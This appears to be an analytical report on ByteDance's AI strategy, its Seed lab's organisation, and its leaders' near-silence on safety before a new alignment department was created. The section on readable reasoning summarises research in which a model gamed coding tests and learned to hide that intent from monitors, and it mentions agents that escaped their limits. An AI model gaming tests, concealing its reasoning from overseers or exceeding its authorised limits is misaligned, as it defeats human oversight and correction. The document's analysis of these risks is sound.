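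The widely quoted figures for ByteDance's spending, $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, are plans under discussion. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reports, citing unnamed people, that the company was "discussing" spending up to $70 billion. Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* (2026) relays the $100 billion from Bloomberg as a possibility, but presents the $70 billion as a commitment. Spending $70 billion would exceed ByteDance's 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion. Nobody has reported how much of the money Seed would get for training.

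### Organising Seed for the attempt

Zhu spent part of his speech on how a company should organise itself so that AGI can emerge. His main example was Seed Edge, the research unit that ByteDance exempted from performance reviews. 钛媒体 adds that the unit has its own computing power. This may matter more than the exemption, since researchers cannot test much without chips. The exemption covers only part of Seed. 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？* explains that in 2025 Wu divided the work into three layers: Edge for long-term exploration, Focus for the next generation of models, and Base for training and delivering the current one.

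Seed has about 1,000 people, and ByteDance gives them separate "Doubao shares" to encourage them to stay. ByteDance has not published the terms. If the value of the shares depends on Doubao's commercial success, they reward that success rather than progress towards AGI.

The reorganisation in August dealt with a more practical problem: data, algorithms and infrastructure came from separate groups, and a fault in any of them could hold up a whole training run. In the second half of 2025 the training of a new Doubao model became unstable as the model grew, and several teams needed about three months to fix it, according to 雷峰网. The reorganisation merged Seed's pre-training data teams for text, code, images and speech into one department, whose duties include data for the oversized model. It moved some reinforcement-learning researchers into another, Horizon RL, which Webull says is responsible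 for raising the upper limit of the models' basic intelligence. The other two new departments adapt models for office work and consumer chat. ByteDance had often let teams compete on the same problem, but it can afford only one or two training runs of this size, so the change was probably unavoidable.

Liang had already revised ByteDance's leadership principles for managers across the company, in a letter he emailed to all staff on 29 June. In the same letter, he presented "trading computation for intelligence" as the company's long-standing method. The principles also apply to businesses far from AI research, so they are better evidence of the culture Liang wants than of how Seed works.

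Seed's managers have backed larger models before. In late 2025 Zeng Yan, a leading researcher on Seedance, proposed training a video model with at least 200 billion parameters. Some colleagues thought 100 billion was safer, but Wu supported the larger plan, and Seedance 2.0 drew wide attention when it came out the following February. That success may not carry over to language models, because ByteDance has more than a decade of experience with video from Douyin and TikTok but no comparable advantage in reasoning or code.

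### What falling behind could cost

Zhu conceded that ByteDance was not fully confident of reaching the top. If it fell behind, he said, it could end up in a very passive position or suffer serious consequences, which he didn't specify.

Consumers have not penalized ByteDance for this approach so far. Doubao had 345 million monthly users in March 2026, more than Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek combined. The risk is greater in coding, where users notice quality quickly and even ByteDance's own product teams had avoided Seed's models. ByteDance also has no stake in a rival that might succeed if it fails. A source close to Seed told LatePost that the plan for the giant model was "like a gamble".

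ByteDance cannot recover money spent on a failed training run, though it could use the data centres for other work. But it could lift the ban on distillation at any time and, by Zhu's own estimate, have a stronger model within months, so the ban is less risky than it sounds, at least for now. If Zhu is right that models' reasoning will become harder to copy, distillation will gradually become less useful as a fallback.

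## Safety: what the leaders say and what they leave out

When Liang talked about safety in 2026, he meant protecting customers' data, respecting their privacy and keeping the trust of regulators and the public. In the known passages from their statements that year, Liang, Zhang and Zhu do not discuss how ByteDance would keep a very capable model under control or stop people from misusing it. Seed set up a department in October to work on both problems.

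### Liang on trust and data

At the January all-hands meeting, Liang told staff that ByteDance would need world-class public trust to reach new heights, because it wanted to provide more fundamental services. According to TMTPost, he said the company would take the concerns of the public and regulators seriously and try to maximise its benefit to society. He also promised high standards in protecting users and clients, especially their data and privacy.

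These promises cover what ByteDance does with people's information, and a bank could make the same ones. They matter for an AI assistant, which may read a user's messages and handle their shopping, and fears about data were a large part of TikTok's trouble in the United States. But they don't address alignment, which concerns how the model itself behaves. A model could keep every user's data private and still help someone make a biological weapon, or delete files without the user's permission.

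Liang was more specific in June, when he spoke to customers of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. 财闻 reports that he had put "strengthening customer trust and security" into his own OKRs, the objectives that ByteDance staff set for themselves. He promised that Volcano Engine would build a "verifiable, traceable" security system to protect customers' data and privacy. A personal target for the chief executive is a stronger commitment than a general appeal to staff, though the summary doesn't specify what customers would be able to verify. The Chinese word he used, 安全, can mean either safety or security, but he almost certainly meant security, since he was speaking to companies that store their data with ByteDance.

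The published excerpts from the August staff meeting cover in-house models, the gap with foreign rivals and the company's core businesses. A long article in 钛媒体 on that meeting and on Zhang's July remarks to Seed quotes nothing about safety from either man. The passages the press reported from Liang's September speech were about office software and investment in the enterprise market. These speeches are known only through excerpts and summaries, so they may have included remarks on safety that nobody reported.

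### Zhu's speech in full

Zhu's speech of 3 December is better evidence, because ByteDance published the whole text. Zhu never uses the word 安全 ("safety" or "security"), and he doesn't mention alignment, misuse or the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system. The closest he comes to discussing responsible conduct is a phrase about buying training data in compliance with the rules.

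Near the end of the text that 凤凰网科技 published, Zhu says that AGI is unlike anything people have created before and may develop beyond anyone's imagination. He then says that "the other side" of AI's development is faster change and greater uncertainty. The only uncertainty he goes on to describe is whether ByteDance will fall behind, not whether AGI could be dangerous.

Zhu also had several natural opportunities to discuss safety. He described EdgeBench, a test Seed released in July to measure how well AI agents learn from their surroundings over very long tasks, and said Seed had found a new scaling law for this kind of learning. An agent that keeps learning after its developer has tested it may come to behave differently from the version that passed. He also talked about robots that run on Seed's general-purpose model and turn what they perceive into actions at high speed. Such robots can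 injure people when they make mistakes. Zhu presented both projects only as steps towards greater intelligence.

The omission is more striking because Zhu is in charge of post-training, which includes teaching a model what to refuse. He was also addressing young AI researchers, seven weeks after Seed had begun a worldwide search for safety researchers. He explained how Seed organises itself, including its exploratory unit, its internal talks and a scheme called Sharp Eye, which rewards staff for pointing out problems in the business and suggesting solutions, but he did not mention the new safety department.

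### Reasoning that people can read

In arguing against distillation, Zhu forecast that models will do more of their thinking in internal numbers instead of text. This change would have serious consequences for safety, but he treated it as a matter of efficiency and competition.

Seed is contributing to this change. At each step of its reasoning, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses it to choose a single token of text. Most of the detail in the hidden state never reaches the text. Seed's Recycler design keeps some of that detail by reusing hidden states. Zhu listed Recycler and the earlier Ouro models among Seed's ways of getting more intelligence from limited computing power.

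Safety researchers value a model's written reasoning because it can reveal what the model is trying to do before it acts, or explain an action that looks harmless by itself. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They trained a model on coding tasks, where it sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second, weaker model caught far more of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and results. The researchers then penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating. Under strong pressure, it kept cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning.

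Later in 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several leading labs and universities, argued that readable reasoning was valuable for oversight but fragile. It named models that reason in internal numbers as one threat, and urged developers to consider how their design choices affect monitoring.

A developer that gives up readable reasoning loses a useful but unreliable check, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to test questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about a quarter of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

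It is unclear how much Recycler would weaken oversight. A model built this way may still write out most of its reasoning, and Zhu gave no measurements. He also didn't say whether Seed will use the design in its next large model. ByteDance could not preserve readable reasoning across the industry alone, since its rivals may also be moving away from it. But a developer concerned about oversight would want to know whether people can still follow what the model is doing, and Zhu did not raise the question. He had some reason to welcome the change, because unreadable reasoning would make ByteDance's models harder to copy.

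### The Alignment and Preparedness department

The strongest evidence that ByteDance does take these risks seriously is a new department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The Paper reported on 13 October that an internal email had announced it. "Preparedness" is AI developers' term for testing and guarding against severe risks from advanced models. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) summarises the email. Yan Lin leads the department and reports to Wu. Its first members come from Seed's existing Responsible AI and Chat teams.

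The department's remit covers the subjects missing from the speeches. It is to reduce misuse and unintended behaviour as models become more capable and act more independently, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*. It is to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to ensure that AI agents finish their tasks without exceeding what people have authorised. Recent experience may explain the emphasis on agents. DoNews's *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门* (2026), which relays the same report, refers to frequent incidents such as cyberattacks caused by agents that had escaped their limits.

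Seed made its own announcement the next day, in a recruitment post on WeChat. The fullest summary is 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed新部门，全球招募10位顶尖研究员攻坚AGI安全* (2026), which divides the work into three parts:

- **Foundations:** writing rules for how models should behave, building a system of safety tests, and making models better at recognising and resisting threats.
- **Training:** finding better safety methods for every stage from pre-training to reinforcement learning, and having models automatically attack and defend against one another to expose weaknesses.
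- **Unknown risks:** developing safety training that carries over to new situations, improving models' own judgement, and building ways to detect harmful behaviour nobody foresaw, stop it and trace its cause.

The third part is the most ambitious. A developer can train a model to refuse a list of known dangerous requests, but it cannot list dangers it has not thought of. Research on less readable reasoning could also make the plan to trace causes harder to carry out. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the department will develop tools to monitor and explain models' behaviour. If Seed adopts designs like Recycler, those tools will have to rely more on a model's internal numbers, which are much harder to interpret than text.

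ByteDance Seed is looking for ten researchers to work in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose, California. Its recruitment page invites them to join in "advancing model capabilities and safety in tandem". Ten people would be about 1% of Seed's staff, but the department also has the transferred employees, whose number ByteDance has not published.

The promise of resources is harder to assess because its wording is ambiguous and ByteDance has given no figures. AsiaOne reports that the team will have computing capacity and research resources "comparable" to those of the teams that build frontier models. The Chinese phrase in 凤凰网科技's report, 相匹配, can also mean "in keeping with", which would commit Seed to less. The promise may mean that each safety researcher gets about as much computing power as a colleague working on capabilities, since a small department could hardly get as much in total as it takes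 to train a giant model. Even parity per researcher would be generous in a company short of advanced chips.

Seed also gave a commercial reason for the investment. It argues in its post that as models improve, safety and alignment no longer only protect against risk but also determine whether a company can deploy its models at scale. This is reassuring in some ways, since a company is likely to keep paying for work it needs to sell its products. Businesses, for example, will not give an agent access to their accounts if it may exceed its instructions. But the need to sell products gives a company less reason to prevent harm to people who are not customers. A user who gets a chatbot's help with a pathogen may be satisfied with the service, so only regulation, liability or the fear of scandal would give the company a commercial motive to prevent such help. Seed has included biological risks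 in the remit anyway, so its concerns seem to go beyond what buyers demand.

The same post connects safety with AGI, which none of the leaders' known statements do. It describes the point of AGI as making advanced intelligence serve people "truly and continually", not only reaching a higher level of intelligence. The post is written on behalf of Seed as a whole, and accounts of the internal email do not name its sender. Wu presumably approved both, since Yan reports to him, but no leader has publicly made the argument in his own name.

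It is also unclear how much power Yan has. Reporting to Wu gives the department direct access to the head of Seed, but Wu is also responsible for catching up with the frontier labs. If safety tests threatened to delay a model, he himself would have to weigh safety against speed. The published accounts don't mention any right for Yan to stop a release or take a dispute to Liang.

The Paper described Seed as the first frontier AI lab in China to create a separate safety and alignment department. DoNews adds that Chinese model developers had mostly left this work to their companies' general compliance systems. Whether Seed was first depends on what counts as a frontier lab and a separate department. The contrast with compliance is more informative, because a compliance team mainly checks that a product meets existing rules, while researchers inside Seed can change how the model is trained.

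Several leading American developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The October accounts mention no such document from ByteDance, no safety commitment it has signed with other developers or governments, and no rating by an outside body. ByteDance may have some of these, since news stories about a new department need not list them. But the announcement describes the rules for model behaviour and the system of safety tests as work still to be done, which suggests that whatever Seed had was incomplete. Seed said it would seek independent testing and work with universities and research institutes, but the accounts name no evaluator and give no date.

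### The "AI data and security" department

ByteDance had already created another department with 安全 in its name. 36Kr's *继Seed、Flow后，字节又成立一个AI一级部门，直指「数据」* calls it AI数据与安全. 安全 can mean either safety or security, and TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) translates it as "safety". An English reader could easily take the department for an AI safety department of the same rank as Seed.

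The reported work is almost entirely about data. According to 36氪, the department's main job is to supply data for all of ByteDance's models, which includes setting standards and buying, generating, cleaning and checking data. Global Data, one of the teams that ByteDance merged into the department starting in June, had about 100 people and its own security and compliance staff. An article that 凤凰网科技 carried in August mentions copyright, privacy and security as problems to solve when preparing data. ByteDance had not replied to 36氪's questions when 36氪 published its report.

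Wang Yinglei, who runs the department, was once in charge of platform responsibility at TikTok, so he has experience of protecting users. His department could also contribute to safety indirectly, for example by removing dangerous material from training data. But none of these reports lists testing models for dangerous abilities, or training them to stay within human limits, among its tasks. "AI data and security" is the better translation of its name, and its existence does not show that ByteDance was working on alignment before October.

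### Why the leaders say so little

One possible explanation is that leaders seldom dwell on danger in motivational speeches. For comparison, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spoke to investors in May 2026 at a private meeting that lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes. A transcript leaked in July. 李 and 温 (2026) report in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an investor in DeepSeek confirmed it was authentic.

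DeepSeek's 梁文锋 made a more dramatic forecast than anyone at ByteDance has made in public. He expects AI first to learn continually, and then to reach a "singularity" at which it can do everything people can do and develop its own next version. Many safety researchers regard that as one of the most dangerous points in AI development, because the systems could improve faster than people could check them. Yet 李 and 温 summarized his presentation in ten themes, and safety is not one of them. Safety is also missing from the summary at the top of 虎嗅's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026), which reproduces a machine-made transcript that DeepSeek had not confirmed. He did speak at length about "restraint" (克制), but he meant taking modest profits and sharing the technology, not slowing its development. He may still have mentioned safety, since a summary of such a long talk could easily omit a short remark.

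If the founder of DeepSeek also said little or nothing about safety, ByteDance's leaders are not unusual. The comparison cannot show whether this is because of the occasion or because both companies give safety a low priority. The occasion probably explains much of what Liang Rubo said, since he was trying to make staff more ambitious or to win customers. It does not explain Zhu's speech well, because he spoke frankly about ByteDance's weaknesses and the possible downsides of its strategy. A few sentences on the new department would have suited that speech and might have attracted applicants.

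ByteDance's leaders may instead leave safety to specialists and regulators. In January Liang promised to take regulators' concerns seriously, and if ByteDance followed the usual Chinese practice, compliance staff handled much of the work before October. Since then Yan has had clear responsibility for it. Delegation would explain why Zhu didn't discuss safety, though he readily discussed data and computing infrastructure, which are also other people's jobs. Even if safety is delegated, only Liang, Wu or perhaps Zhang could delay ByteDance's planned giant model, or accept a less efficient design because its reasoning is easier to monitor.

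The third explanation, that safety was a low priority, best fits the record up to the summer. Safety was not among the reported priorities in Seed's plan for 2026, and none of the four departments created when ByteDance reorganised Seed in August was for safety. Seed dates from 2023, but its Alignment and Preparedness department did not follow until October. The explanation has been weaker since then, because a company that did not care about safety would have little reason to seek ten senior researchers and promise them scarce computing power. AsiaOne notes growing scrutiny of AI agents in both China and the United States, so reputation may be part of the motive, but reputation alone would not require giving the department such a detailed remit.

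Safety was probably a minor concern for ByteDance's leaders until agents became capable enough to cause trouble for customers, which made it important enough to need its own department. It is not yet part of how they explain their pursuit of AGI. Zhu's speech came too soon after the department's creation to show whether that will change. Seed's next large model will be a better test, because ByteDance will have to decide whether to publish safety results with it and whether to let outsiders examine it before release.
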